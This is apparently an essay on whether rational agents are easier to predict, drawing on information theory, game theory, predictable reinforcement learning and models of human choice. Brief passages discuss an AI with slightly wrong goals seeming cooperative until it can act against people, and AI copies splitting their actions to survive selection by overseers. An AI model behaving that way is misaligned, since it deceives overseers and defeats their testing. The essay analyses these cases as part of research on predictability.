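H(A|U) is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the observer learned the purpose. The mutual information, I(A;U), is the uncertainty that learning the purpose would remove. A rational visitor takes the bus to the sight they want, so H(A|U) is 0 and I(A;U) is 3.3 bits. For a visitor who picks a bus at random, H(A|U) is 3.3 bits and I(A;U) is 0. For a visitor who takes the right bus nine times in ten, and otherwise one of the other nine at random, H(A|U) is 0.8 bits and I(A;U) is 2.5 bits.

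The total is the same for all three visitors, so the observer can't predict any of them better than the others. The forecasting claim fails here because it assumes that the observer knows the purpose. Rationality makes H(A|U) small, but the uncertainty of an observer who doesn't know the purpose is H(A).

One observation changes this. Suppose the visitor returns to the same station the next day with the same purpose, then travels to another town. That town has the same ten kinds of sight, and the observer knows its bus routes. The table gives the observer's uncertainty in bits.

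| Visitor | First choice | Same station again | New town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to a favourite kind of sight | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Picked one bus at random for each station and sticks to it | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Picks at random every time | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The visitor in the middle row repeats themselves perfectly without pursuing anything, so repetition alone doesn't show that an agent has a purpose. The advantage of a purpose appears in the new town, and Kalai's learnability theorem measures the same advantage for rankings.

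The first choice is easier to predict when different purposes call for the same action. If one bus serves eight of the ten sights, the observer's uncertainty about the first choice falls from 3.3 bits to 0.9. But seeing the visitor board that bus still leaves eight possible purposes, or 3 bits of uncertainty about the purpose. For a rational agent with one best action for each purpose, H(A) equals I(A;U). Seeing the action therefore reduces the observer's uncertainty about the purpose, on average, by exactly as much as the observer's initial uncertainty about the action. If all ten kinds of visitor would begin by buying a day ticket, the observer can be certain of the purchase but will learn nothing about the purpose from it.

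An agent with a known purpose can also be hard to predict if many actions serve that purpose equally well. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes an agent that has to cross an empty area in a maze, with so many possible routes that its next step is hard to guess. On a grid, a robot that must go five steps right and five steps up has 252 shortest routes. An observer who knows the robot's destination, and knows that it always takes a shortest route, still can't tell which one it will take.

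### When the agent is more able than the observer

*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, discusses Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue was better at chess than its programmers, so they couldn't have predicted its every move. If they could, they would have been able to play as well as it did by making the moves they predicted. But they knew it would try to win, so they could forecast the result of a game better than the moves. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that nobody could write a story about a human with amplified intelligence.

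A novice playing Deep Blue can be far less certain about its moves than about the result. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves at every turn and the novice gives each a 5% chance. That is 4.3 bits of uncertainty per move, or about 170 bits over 40 moves. If the novice is also 99% sure of losing, the uncertainty about the result is less than 0.1 bits.

Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random, using the probabilities a novice assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The novice's forecast of the next move in any position is therefore the same for both programs, but the novice expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a fair chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move the novice thought unlikely, the move is probably good for a reason the novice missed, and the novice should expect a worse result, whereas the same move from RandomBlue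 is probably a blunder.

A reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't hold both sets of beliefs. Its forecasts for every move in every position would determine its forecast for the whole game, so it would have to give both programs the same chance of winning. The novice can't do that calculation, so they can know something about where the moves lead that their move-by-move forecasts leave out. The forecasting claim assumes that anyone who knows an agent's purpose can work out which action serves it best. In chess, the purpose and the position may determine the move, but only someone able to work out that move can use them to predict it.

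Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tries to prove this. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. He concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of such a system, even if they know its final goals.

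The proof rules out predicting every decision, but many decisions are still easy to predict. A strong chess player whose king has only one legal way out of check will take it. According to Arbital, the effect may disappear in a simple, closed domain where people already know the best play. In noughts and crosses, for example, no player, however intelligent, can find a surprising way to beat a careful child. This example also counts against Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the agent and the observer.

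An observer with a copy of a deterministic chess program can also find out its next move by running it on the same position, even without knowing anything about chess. This works only if the observer can reproduce the situation exactly. Yampolskiy may not count it as prediction, since he cites Stephen Wolfram's view that nobody can predict the behaviour of complex programs without running them, but an opponent would still learn the move in advance.

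Yampolskiy accepts that observers can predict better than chance, and says the limit matters most for very intelligent systems in new domains. That may not be accurate enough for an opponent, because a few wrong forecasts can matter more than all the right ones, as with the nurse's rare emergencies.

Yampolskiy also reviews other people's views on what could be predicted about a superintelligence. Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Nick Bostrom expects that if several such systems compete, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld's work on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules, provides a precedent for such broad forecasts. Some of these grids have predictable large-scale behaviour even though there is no shortcut for predicting each cell. Yampolskiy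 also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, on the "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

### Why outcomes can be easier to forecast

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* explains this balance without relying on rationality. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a broad range of starting points, called its basin of attraction, to a small set of end states, even if something disturbs it on the way.

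Flint's simplest example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate x and repeatedly changes it to make (x² − 2)² smaller. Starting from 1, the first step takes the estimate to 1.004, and it eventually settles at about 1.414. If somebody changes the estimate to 3 halfway through, every later step is different, but the program still ends at 1.414. Similarly, if someone removes a wall overnight from a house under construction, the builders replace it, and the house still ends up matching the plans. By contrast, moving one billiard ball a few inches during play is likely to change where all the balls come to rest.

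An observer who knows the basin and the end states can therefore forecast the outcome without knowing the starting point, the disturbances or the steps. This is also true of systems that aren't agents. A ball in a valley will roll to the bottom, and a tree will grow upwards after losing a branch. Agents can overcome more disturbance than a ball can. A barrier halfway down the slope will stop the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over.

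The forecast fails for starting points outside the basin. The code in Flint's essay doesn't work with every first estimate of the square root, although Flint writes that any number will do. A negative estimate leads to −1.414, and an estimate of 100 overshoots so far that the numbers grow without limit. An observer who had tried only small positive numbers would have no warning of either result.

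### When the outcome depends on an unknown goal

Forecasting an outcome in this way requires knowing the agent's goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had chosen it. If an observer is wrong about the goal, the forecast gets worse as the agent gets more capable, as with the mother who may be losing to her son on purpose.

An agent's ability can even make the outcome harder to forecast when its goal is unknown. Suppose someone buys a field, and an observer thinks they are equally likely to want any of ten things there, such as an orchard, a car park or a house. If the buyer has no money left, the observer can be fairly sure that the land will still be a field next year. If the buyer is rich and competent, the land will become whichever of the ten they want, and the observer's uncertainty about the outcome is 3.3 bits, by the same formula used for actions. When an agent is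 capable, uncertainty about its goal becomes uncertainty about the outcome.

Flint describes a property of some systems, retargetability, that makes them harder to predict. A small change to a few places in a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a different room, just as reliably as before. No similarly small change would make a ball roll to a different valley. Both outcomes are easy to forecast if nothing has changed, but an observer can see the shape of the valley and usually can't see the robot's memory.

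Arbital points out that an observer can sometimes draw conclusions about an agent's behaviour without knowing its final goal. Someone who found a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that it was built to move electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity was for. Many goals require energy. This helps an observer forecast the means an agent will use, but not what the agent will do with them.

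Chess also makes outcome forecasts look more useful than they often are. A game has three possible results, and nothing Deep Blue does on the way to winning affects anything off the board. Outside a game, how an agent reaches an outcome matters too. Yampolskiy argues that a desirable state of the world can be reached in infinitely many ways, most of them unsafe. A customer can correctly forecast that a courier will deliver a parcel by noon without predicting whether the courier will speed past a school on the way.

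### When being predictable is costly

In some games, a rational player has a reason to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same time. If the coins match, Ben pays Ann a dollar, and if they don't, Ann pays Ben a dollar. If Ann plays heads with probability p, Ben gains 2p − 1 dollars on average by playing tails and 1 − 2p by playing heads. When p is above one half, he should always play tails, but then Ann should always play tails too. Ben should then switch to heads, and Ann should follow, so no pair of definite choices is stable.

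The only stable arrangement is for both players to choose at random with equal probability. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is optimal given the others'. An observer who knows both players' purposes and that they are playing this equilibrium still has a full bit of uncertainty about each choice. The forecasting claim depends on the false assumption that an agent loses nothing by being predictable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reason for training agents to act randomly in games and in settings with several agents, where others may exploit predictable behaviour.

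Ann and Ben can at least predict each other's probabilities. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that even this can become impossible when the players don't know each other's tastes. In their version of the game, the players win treats instead of dollars. If both coins show heads, Ben buys Ann an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, he buys her a milkshake. If Ann plays heads and Ben plays tails, she buys him a Coke, and if she plays tails and he plays heads, she buys him a bag of chips. Ann and Ben play once a day, and their tastes stay fixed, but neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

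Suppose Ben has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, ending on heads. Ann wants to match him and predicts tails for day eleven, so she will play tails. But Ben wants to avoid a match, and if he is good at predicting Ann, he foresees this and plays heads, which makes her prediction wrong. Whenever both players settle on a definite choice, at least one has predicted badly, so they can both predict well only if at least one intends to choose at random.

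A strictly rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth exactly the same. Suppose Ben thinks Ann is equally likely to play heads or tails, values buying her either treat at −1, and values a coke at 1. He is indifferent only if the chips are also worth exactly 1. If they are worth 1.01, he will play heads for certain. Only finitely many sequences of play could precede any given day, so he has only finitely many possible forecasts of Ann's behaviour. If his tastes could be anywhere in a continuous range, the chance that they make him indifferent under any of those forecasts is zero.

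James Jordan first used this kind of argument for players who care only about today's treat. Foster and Young's theorem extends it to players who also care about the future, under these conditions:

- Two players repeat a game forever. In the original game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and every Nash equilibrium gives every action some chance.
- Before play starts, small random amounts drawn from a continuous range change the payoffs. Each player knows their own payoffs and how the amounts were drawn, but not the other player's payoffs.
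- Both players see every action, and they base their forecasts only on the actions they have seen.
- Both are perfectly rational given their forecasts, and give future rewards less weight than present ones, by any amount.

If the random changes are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. A player learns to predict if they forecast the probabilities of the other's actions with an average squared error that approaches zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts. The players' behaviour also fails to settle close to a Nash equilibrium.

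The proof begins by supposing that both players predict well for a long stretch. Since one player's gain is nearly the other's loss, neither can expect to gain much. Each must therefore choose at random every day, because otherwise the other would predict the choice and exploit it. But players choose at random every day only if they are exactly indifferent between their options each time, and this is possible for almost no payoffs.

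Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that rational players will learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is using. John Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to satisfy in games like matching pennies. Suppose Ann believes that Ben tosses the same biased coin every day, and Ben believes the same of her. Each then finds one option slightly better and chooses it with certainty, switching as the evidence changes, so neither is using a strategy that the other thought possible.

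Foster and Young note that the problem affects the players, and that an outside observer may still find regularities. If each player assumes that the other will keep choosing heads as often as in the past, and makes the best response to that, the long-run frequencies of their choices approach those of the equilibrium. An outsider who knew both players' tastes and methods could even forecast each definite choice. The theorem also assumes strict rationality, so it doesn't cover players who choose the better option only slightly more often when it is only slightly better.

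Varying one's actions can be an advantage even without an opponent. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) considers many copies of an AI agent under selection, where people reward doing the task in some generations and good conduct in others. If every copy always takes the same action, the lineage dies out the first time people reward the other action. Giving the agent a second objective doesn't help unless the copies are also divided between the two actions.

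For example, suppose people reward copies that do the task in six generations out of ten, and copies that don't in the other four. Each rewarded copy leaves two copies in the next generation, and the others leave none. A lineage that puts 60% of its copies on the task multiplies by 1.2 in six of the generations and by 0.8 in the other four, so it grows by 22% over the ten. With an even split it stays the same size, and with all its copies on the task it dies out. An observer can forecast how the whole lineage will divide, but the best forecast for any one copy is right only about 60% of the time.

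### When circumstances change

A strictly rational agent takes the better of two actions however small the difference between them, so a small change in circumstances can change its choice. Suppose a commuter wants the shortest journey, and the train takes 30 minutes while the bus takes 31. She takes the train every day, but if it slows to 32 minutes, she will switch entirely to the bus.

A noisily rational commuter would change his behaviour less sharply. If β is 1 per minute, he takes the train 73% of the time before the timetable changes and 27% afterwards. An observer who knows about the new timetable can predict the strictly rational commuter perfectly and the noisy one 73% of the time. An observer who hasn't heard about it, and keeps forecasting the train, is wrong every day about the strictly rational commuter but still right 27% of the time about the noisy one. Consistency therefore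 helps an observer who has the right information, but it also means that a small mistake about circumstances reduces the observer's accuracy much more.

Two actions that are almost equally good for an agent can have very different effects on everyone else. Suppose a firm cares only about cost, and can dispose of its waste legally for £1,000 or dump it in a river for £1,010, including the expected fine. It will dispose of the waste legally. If the legal price rises by £20, the firm will save £10 by dumping the waste instead, and will pollute the town's river even though its purpose hasn't changed.

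A large change can also surprise an observer. Suppose a business partner who cares only about money earns £10,000 a year from honest dealing and could steal £60,000 at any time, which would end the partnership. If the partnership has a 90% chance of continuing each year, honest dealing is worth £100,000 on average (10,000 ÷ 0.1), so the partner stays honest. If that chance falls to 80%, honest dealing is worth £50,000, and the partner steals.

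An observer could not have predicted this from ten years of good behaviour, because a partner who would never steal and one who is honest only while it pays would have behaved identically. The same problem arose in the day ticket example, where every purpose led to the same action, so the observer learned nothing about which one the agent had. A partner who stole at random in one year out of ten would be easier to find out, because they would have only a 35% chance of getting through ten years without stealing. The observer's mistake is to assume that conditions will stay the same.

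Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, made a similar point about AI in a 2023 essay. He argued that a coherent system with slightly wrong goals might seem cooperative until its goals conflicted with people's interests, and then act against them. If a system were incoherent, developers would notice at every stage. Sohl-Dickstein thinks incoherence is the more likely problem, partly because of a small survey of colleagues. Like azsantosk, he regards pursuing a single goal as an "extremely strong constraint" on behaviour, but he expects a system under that constraint to surprise people more than an incoherent one would.

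The comparison depends on how often the incoherent system fails. If it fails in a tenth of its tasks, testing will soon reveal the problem. But a system that fails at random in one task out of 10,000 has a 90% chance of completing a thousand test tasks without a mistake, so its failures would also surprise its developers. More testing would eventually reveal those failures, but under the same conditions it would never expose the partner who is waiting for a better opportunity.

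### Paying for predictability

A program can pursue a reward well and still be hard to predict. For this reason, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues reward predictability separately in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023). They point out that ordinary reinforcement learning does not reward a robot for moving in ways that people can anticipate. Many training methods even encourage random actions so that the program explores.

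Their program maximises

expected reward − k × entropy rate

The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about where the agent will be next, given where it has been. The designer chooses k, the most reward the agent will give up for each unit of predictability. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per step in a crowded corridor and 0.9 in an empty one. In the crowded corridor, people jostle it into any of four equally likely positions, which gives an entropy rate of 2 bits. In the empty one, it always moves as intended. If the reward is also averaged per step, the crowded corridor is worth 1 − 2k and the empty one 0.9, so the robot takes the empty corridor whenever k is above 0.05.

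The uncertainty has two sources, the environment and the agent's own random choices. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate only the environment's part, using a model that the agent learns as it trains. They prove that a deterministic policy can minimise the full entropy rate, and that any deterministic policy that minimises the environment's part also minimises the whole. The agent can therefore learn to avoid unpredictable parts of its environment without being penalised directly for exploring.

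They tested this in simulated driving, where a car earned reward for keeping to a desired speed and lost reward for collisions. The reward per step below is the average total reward divided by the average length of a drive. The entropy rate can be negative because positions and speeds vary continuously, but a lower rate still means more predictable behaviour.

| Training on the highway | Total reward | Steps | Reward per step | Average speed | Entropy rate |
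|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 18.9 | 24.4 | 0.77 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
| k = 0.1 | 21.1 | 28.6 | 0.74 | 5.11 | −1.43 |
| k = 1 | 20.9 | 29.6 | 0.71 | 5.05 | −1.51 |

The cars trained to be predictable slowed down and stopped overtaking. They earned less reward at each step, but their drives lasted longer, so they earned slightly more in total. The difference is small compared with how much the totals varied. The results show that driving predictably can conflict with driving fast, but they don't show that the optimal driver is unpredictable, because a standard car that earned less in total than a more predictable one can't have been driving optimally.

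Later work on simulated walking and running robots found a clearer benefit. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) penalises the number of bits needed to describe a robot's actions to someone who can see its state. A second network tries to predict each action from the previous action and the robot's state before and after the action. The robot gets extra reward when the prediction is good, which favours a regular, repeating gait.

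Their robots had higher average scores on all six tasks than robots trained by the same method without the penalty. The scores were 479 and 317 on one humanoid walking task, and 842 and 811 on a running task, where the margins of error overlapped. The predictable robots also coped better with changes. When the researchers made the robots' bodies 50% heavier, the predictable ones kept 80% of their score and the others kept 73%. Increasing the weight given to predictability a hundredfold roughly halved the size of the compressed file needed to store one robot's movements.

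In these tasks, a preference for predictable movement helped the robots learn to serve their original purpose better. You et al. suggest that this preference removes unnecessary variation, which is plausible for walking, where no opponent is trying to guess the next step. They expect the same preference to do harm in tasks that require unpredictable behaviour, such as poker.

Rewarding predictability alone can stop an agent from doing anything useful. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* reports that, in the maze with the empty area, the agent might never reach its goal because it could keep repeating an action that the observer expected but that didn't move it. The researchers had to add a small penalty for every step to get the agent across the empty area.

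## Irrational behaviour that is easy to predict, and the evidence from people

The agent that kept repeating a useless move in the maze was easy to predict because its behaviour was regular. Regular behaviour does not have to serve a purpose, and some simple rules produce choices that no ranking of the options could explain.

### Regularity without a purpose

If five items, A to E, are arranged clockwise in a circle, a chooser could prefer each item to the next two. These preferences form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E and E beats A. Yet this one rule predicts the choice in all ten pairs. The same holds for any larger odd number of items if the chooser prefers each one to the next half of the other items. With 101 items, each preferred to the next 50, the rule predicts the choice in all 5,050 pairs.

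One natural measure of inconsistency is the number of three-item cycles in a chooser's answers. Five items make ten groups of three. A chooser with a ranking has no cycles, one that tosses a coin for each pair has 2.5 on average, and the circular chooser has five, which is the maximum possible.

An observer who knows the rule but not the order of the items can still learn from the chooser's past choices. There are only 24 ways to arrange five items round the circle, compared with 120 rankings. If all 24 are equally likely and the chooser has taken A over B and B over C, there is a 75% chance that it will take C over A. An observer who assumed a ranking would be certain that it would take A over C. Predicting new choices from past ones therefore depends on knowing how the choices are related. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) note in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that existing methods for predicting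 an opponent also often need restrictive assumptions based on some knowledge of that opponent.

The chooser who always takes the second-cheapest wine is another example. If the list has bottles at £18, £22, £25 and £40, this person orders the £22 bottle. If the £18 bottle sells out, they order the £25 one instead, which fails the menu test. Explaining these choices with rankings alone takes several rankings, but an observer can predict them by ranking the wines by price and picking the second-cheapest, even when neither person has seen the wines before.

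Exploiting an irrational agent also depends on predicting what it will do. If the corrupt dean offered his swaps in the opposite direction, the candidate would refuse them all. A candidate who accepted offers at random could still lose money, but the dean would be relying on a prediction of how often the candidate accepts.

Economists use this idea to measure inconsistency in shopping. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the money pump index, the share of a person's spending that a trader could extract by exploiting contradictions in their purchases. The shopper who paid £12 for each of two baskets of apples and pears could have bought each for £9 in the other week. A trader who bought each basket when it was cheap and sold it to her when it was expensive would make £6 from her £24, so her index is 25%. But the trader has to buy each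 basket in a week when she doesn't want it, so if her next purchase were unpredictable, the trader might be left with unsold fruit.

### Predicting people from their purposes

If a woman runs towards a bus stop as a bus pulls in, most observers would predict that she will get on. They assume she wants to catch the bus and is doing what will achieve that. Daniel Dennett called this method of treating a system as a rational agent the intentional stance.

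In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz describes a stronger view, drawn from Dennett and Donald Davidson, that minds, beliefs and intentions may emerge only when we interpret behaviour as directed at goals. If so, studying people as we study volcanoes, without assuming they have goals, might leave no psychology at all. But even if psychology needs goals, predictions based on them could still be inaccurate.

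Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum turned the intentional stance into a mathematical model in 2009. They showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze with several marked goals, and asked which goal it was heading for. The model inferred the goal by inverse planning. For each goal, it calculated how likely a roughly efficient planner would be to make the observed moves, then used Bayes' rule to infer how likely each goal was.

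Suppose a figure could be heading for goal A or goal B, and it walks past the only opening that leads to B. If an efficient planner would do this 90% of the time when heading for A and 10% of the time when heading for B, and both goals were equally likely at first, there is now a 90% chance that the goal is A. In three experiments, inverse planning predicted people's judgements well. Allowing the figure to change its goal along the way could improve the fit, much as it did for Orseau and colleagues' triangle.

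These experiments tested how people interpret a figure's movements, which the researchers had designed themselves. Even a perfect match between the model and people's judgements would show only that people expect others to pursue goals efficiently, not that they do. Observers could all expect far too much efficiency and still agree with each other. People rely on this assumption every day, which suggests that it is useful, but measuring how useful requires comparing forecasts with what people actually do.

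### Predicting people from their errors

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people depart from expected utility in regular ways. Most of the people in one of their experiments preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. But most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice means that

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

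Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000)

which is the opposite of the second choice. No utility function can therefore explain both choices under the expected utility rule. An observer who saw the first choice and assumed expected utility would make the wrong forecast for the second, whereas one who knew about this common error would probably get it right.

Someone who makes both choices can still rank every gamble consistently, so they are irrational only by von Neumann and Morgenstern's stricter standard. But in the decoy effect, people regularly depart from any single ranking. In Aronowitz's example, a diner slightly prefers aubergine to Xi'an noodles, but is drawn to the Xi'an noodles after noticing that the menu also offers Lanzhou noodles, which they like less than Xi'an noodles. Experiments have found various forms of this pattern, in which adding an option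 that is similar to another but worse tends to make people choose the better of the two. A forecaster can therefore predict the direction of the change.

Aronowitz gives two accounts of the diner that use the same mathematics. In one, based on work by Andrew Howes and colleagues, the diner has fixed, consistent preferences but only a noisy sense of what they are, so noticing that Xi'an noodles are clearly better than another option is a hint that they are good. In the other, based on work by Thomas Icard, the diner has no fixed preferences, and their preferences are the tendencies that produce these varying impressions. The accounts differ on how the diner is rational, but they give the same predictions, so someone who only wants to predict what the diner will order doesn't have to choose between them.

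The largest comparison of such theories for risky choices is by Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They collected people's choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than thirty times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They trained neural networks to find the best version of each theory, rather than testing only formulas that economists had proposed. For expected utility, for example, a network could learn any way of valuing money, but it had to multiply each value by its probability and add the results. They trained each network on about 9,000 of the pairs and tested it on about 1,000 others.

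| Theory | What it allows | How often it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any way of valuing money | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Also any way of weighting probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two ways of valuing money and two of weighting probabilities, with the balance depending on the pair | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Any pattern of choices between the gambles | 84.81% |

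Expected utility, the most restrictive of these theories, did much better than tossing a coin, which would be right half the time. Its improvement over the coin was about nine tenths as large as the unconstrained network's. This supports azsantosk's forecasting claim, at least for simple gambles with money, where the observer can safely assume that people want more of it.

The rest of the improvement came mostly from dropping the assumption that people value each gamble separately. Peterson and colleagues found that the value people place on one gamble's outcomes depends on the other gamble's outcomes. A theory that allows this can produce intransitive choices, so it need not fit any single ordering. Prospect theory also did comparatively badly when every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. The mixture of theories handles such pairs by learning a fixed probability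 that people will take the worse gamble. A forecaster can therefore estimate how often people will make this choice, even though nobody who wants money has a reason to make it.

These figures are limited evidence about individuals because they measure whether a theory predicts what most people chose, and a majority can be consistent even when its members are not. But the mixture also predicted individual participants slightly better than a standard version of prospect theory did, with an average squared error of 0.058 compared with 0.063.

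With datasets of the size that earlier researchers had used, theories designed by people tended to predict better than flexible networks, and the networks did better only with much more data. This fits the learning theorems, because an observer needs fewer examples to choose among fewer possible rules. Peysakhovich and Naecker (2017) also found that a restrictive theory can do well with less data, using 6,000 choices made by more than 600 people. For gambles with known odds, expected utility with adjustable probability weights and separate settings for each person predicted new choices as well as machine learning did. When the odds were unknown, standard theories did worse than machine learning.

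Neural networks also predict choices well when people play against each other. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) trained a network on over 90,000 decisions from more than 2,400 two-player games. It predicted people's choices more accurately than the leading theories of strategic behaviour.

Prospect theory may correct only the smaller of people's departures from expected utility. It relaxes the independence axiom, which the choices between 3,000 and 4,000 pounds violate, but its standard modern version still assumes a single consistent ordering. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) tested all the axioms of expected utility together, person by person. For the vast majority of people, departures from independence were small compared with departures from having a consistent ordering,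 from preferring stochastically dominant gambles, or from both. But the size of these departures doesn't show whether they are regular enough to predict.

### Predicting people without a theory of their purposes

Centaur, a language model trained on human choices, predicts people's behaviour without anyone specifying what they want or how they go wrong. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, took Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it further on 160 psychology experiments written out in ordinary language. The experiments contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and included gambles, memory tasks and learning from rewards. The training adjusted a small set of added parameters, 0.15% as many as in the original model, to make people's actual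 responses more probable.

To test Centaur, Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment. Centaur predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one experiment. The average error, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the choice the person made, was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.56 for the specialised models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 57% and 56% for that choice. Centaur's advantage is consistent but modest, and people still often chose an option to which it had given a lower probability than another.

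Centaur also did well in some experiments that were not in its training data. One changed the story in a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, and Centaur's error was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a specialised model. Another added a third option to a task that had two. The specialised model's error rose to 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 expected from guessing at random, while Centaur's was 0.42. On logical reasoning, which was also missing from its training, Centaur did better than Llama but typically gave a person's response a probability of only 19%.

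In another test, Centaur predicted the responses of either people or an artificial agent in economic games. The researchers had matched the artificial agent's statistics to those of people. Centaur was right 64% of the time about people and 35% of the time about the artificial agent, and human participants had shown the same difference in the original study. Centaur had therefore learned patterns specific enough to people that they led to wrong predictions about the artificial agent.

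Most of the criticism concerns what Centaur explains. Binz and colleagues present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, but Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads away from one, towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. That objection does not affect the accuracy of Centaur's forecasts. If Pirolli is right, Centaur is further evidence that an observer can predict people without understanding how they choose. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the concern that Centaur's results may partly reflect what it learned about these particular datasets, which would affect prediction too. The tests on new experiments partly address this concern, but new experiments in psychology can closely resemble old ones.

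*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) accepts that Centaur predicts choices well but finds that the behaviour it generates differs systematically from people's. When Centaur predicts a participant's fiftieth choice, it is given the first 49. When it simulates a participant, it is given only the choices it has already generated, so small errors can accumulate. One of the tests used reversal learning, in which participants must adapt when the better option becomes the worse one. Binz and colleagues had simulated three other tasks and found behaviour similar to people's. In one, Centaur scored 54.1 on average and people scored 52.8. So Centaur may be good at predicting someone's next choice from their earlier ones, but less reliable at predicting a long series of choices in advance.

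No model can predict people perfectly if they would answer the same question differently on another occasion. Sifar and Srivastava (2022), in *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models*, measured how consistently people repeat their own choices between risky options. They conclude that human preferences are irreducibly noisy, so the precision of recent models is illusory. Suppose someone takes a particular gamble 85% of the time, deciding afresh on each occasion. They will make the same choice twice only about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), and the best possible forecast of a single choice will be right 85% of the time.

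### Are consistent people easier to predict?

Researchers could test azsantosk's forecasting claim directly by measuring how consistent each person is, predicting that person's later choices by several methods, and checking whether the best forecasts are more accurate for more consistent people. No published study seems to report this comparison.

The closest study is by Keaton Ellis, Shachar Kariv and Erkut Ozbay, described in Ellis's *Microeconomic Model Analyses* (2023). Nearly 1,000 people divided a budget between assets whose payoffs depended on chance. The researchers compared a standard economic model with several machine learning models, using completeness and restrictiveness, the measures introduced by Fudenberg and colleagues. The economic model did better than all the others, and its advantage was larger for people whose choices came closer to fitting a single ordering. In a talk,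 *What can the demand analyst learn from machine learning?* (2023), Ellis reported that this relationship held whatever people's attitudes to risk.

This shows that consistency makes an economic model more useful relative to the alternatives, but not that it makes people easier to predict. Suppose the economic model has an error of 20 for an inconsistent person and machine learning has an error of 21. For a consistent person, the errors might be 10 and 15, which would mean that the consistent person is easier to predict. But they might also be 20 and 25. The economic model's advantage would grow from 1 to 5 in both cases, but in the second the best forecast would still have an error of 20.

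Sources also disagree somewhat about which method performed better. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) cites a 2023 paper by the same three researchers as an example of machine learning outperforming classic models of choice under uncertainty. The disagreement may come from using two measures, because a flexible model can predict more accurately and still score worse on restrictiveness.

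Even a clear result from one kind of task might not apply to others. Chen and colleagues studied 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They measured how consistent each person's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables were over two years, then gave the same people 22 choices about how to divide tokens between two accounts. The prices varied, and each account had a 50% chance of being the one that paid out. People who were more consistent with the tokens were not more consistent in the supermarket, whichever index of consistency the researchers used.

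People's consistency scores were more closely related when the tasks were more alike. In a second experiment, 302 other customers made choices about risk, sharing with others and food, and their consistency was moderately correlated across the three tasks. Within the supermarket, people's consistency in one period or type of food was generally only weakly related to their consistency in another. Purchases there were more random than choices in the experiments, and their consistency varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. Chen and colleagues conclude that consistency may be several skills instead of one. A forecaster who knows that someone is consistent about investments therefore has little reason to expect the same person to be consistent when buying groceries.

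### Four combinations

An agent can be rational or irrational, and its next choice can be easy or hard to predict. The examples below assume an observer who knows the agent's tastes and any rule it follows, but can't foresee the result of a coin toss.

| | Easy to predict | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational** | A listener who always picks the higher of two songs in a fixed ranking | Ann, who plays heads or tails with equal probability in matching pennies |
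| **Irrational** | The circular chooser, who takes A over B, B over D and D over A | A chooser who tosses a fresh coin for every pair and often contradicts earlier choices |

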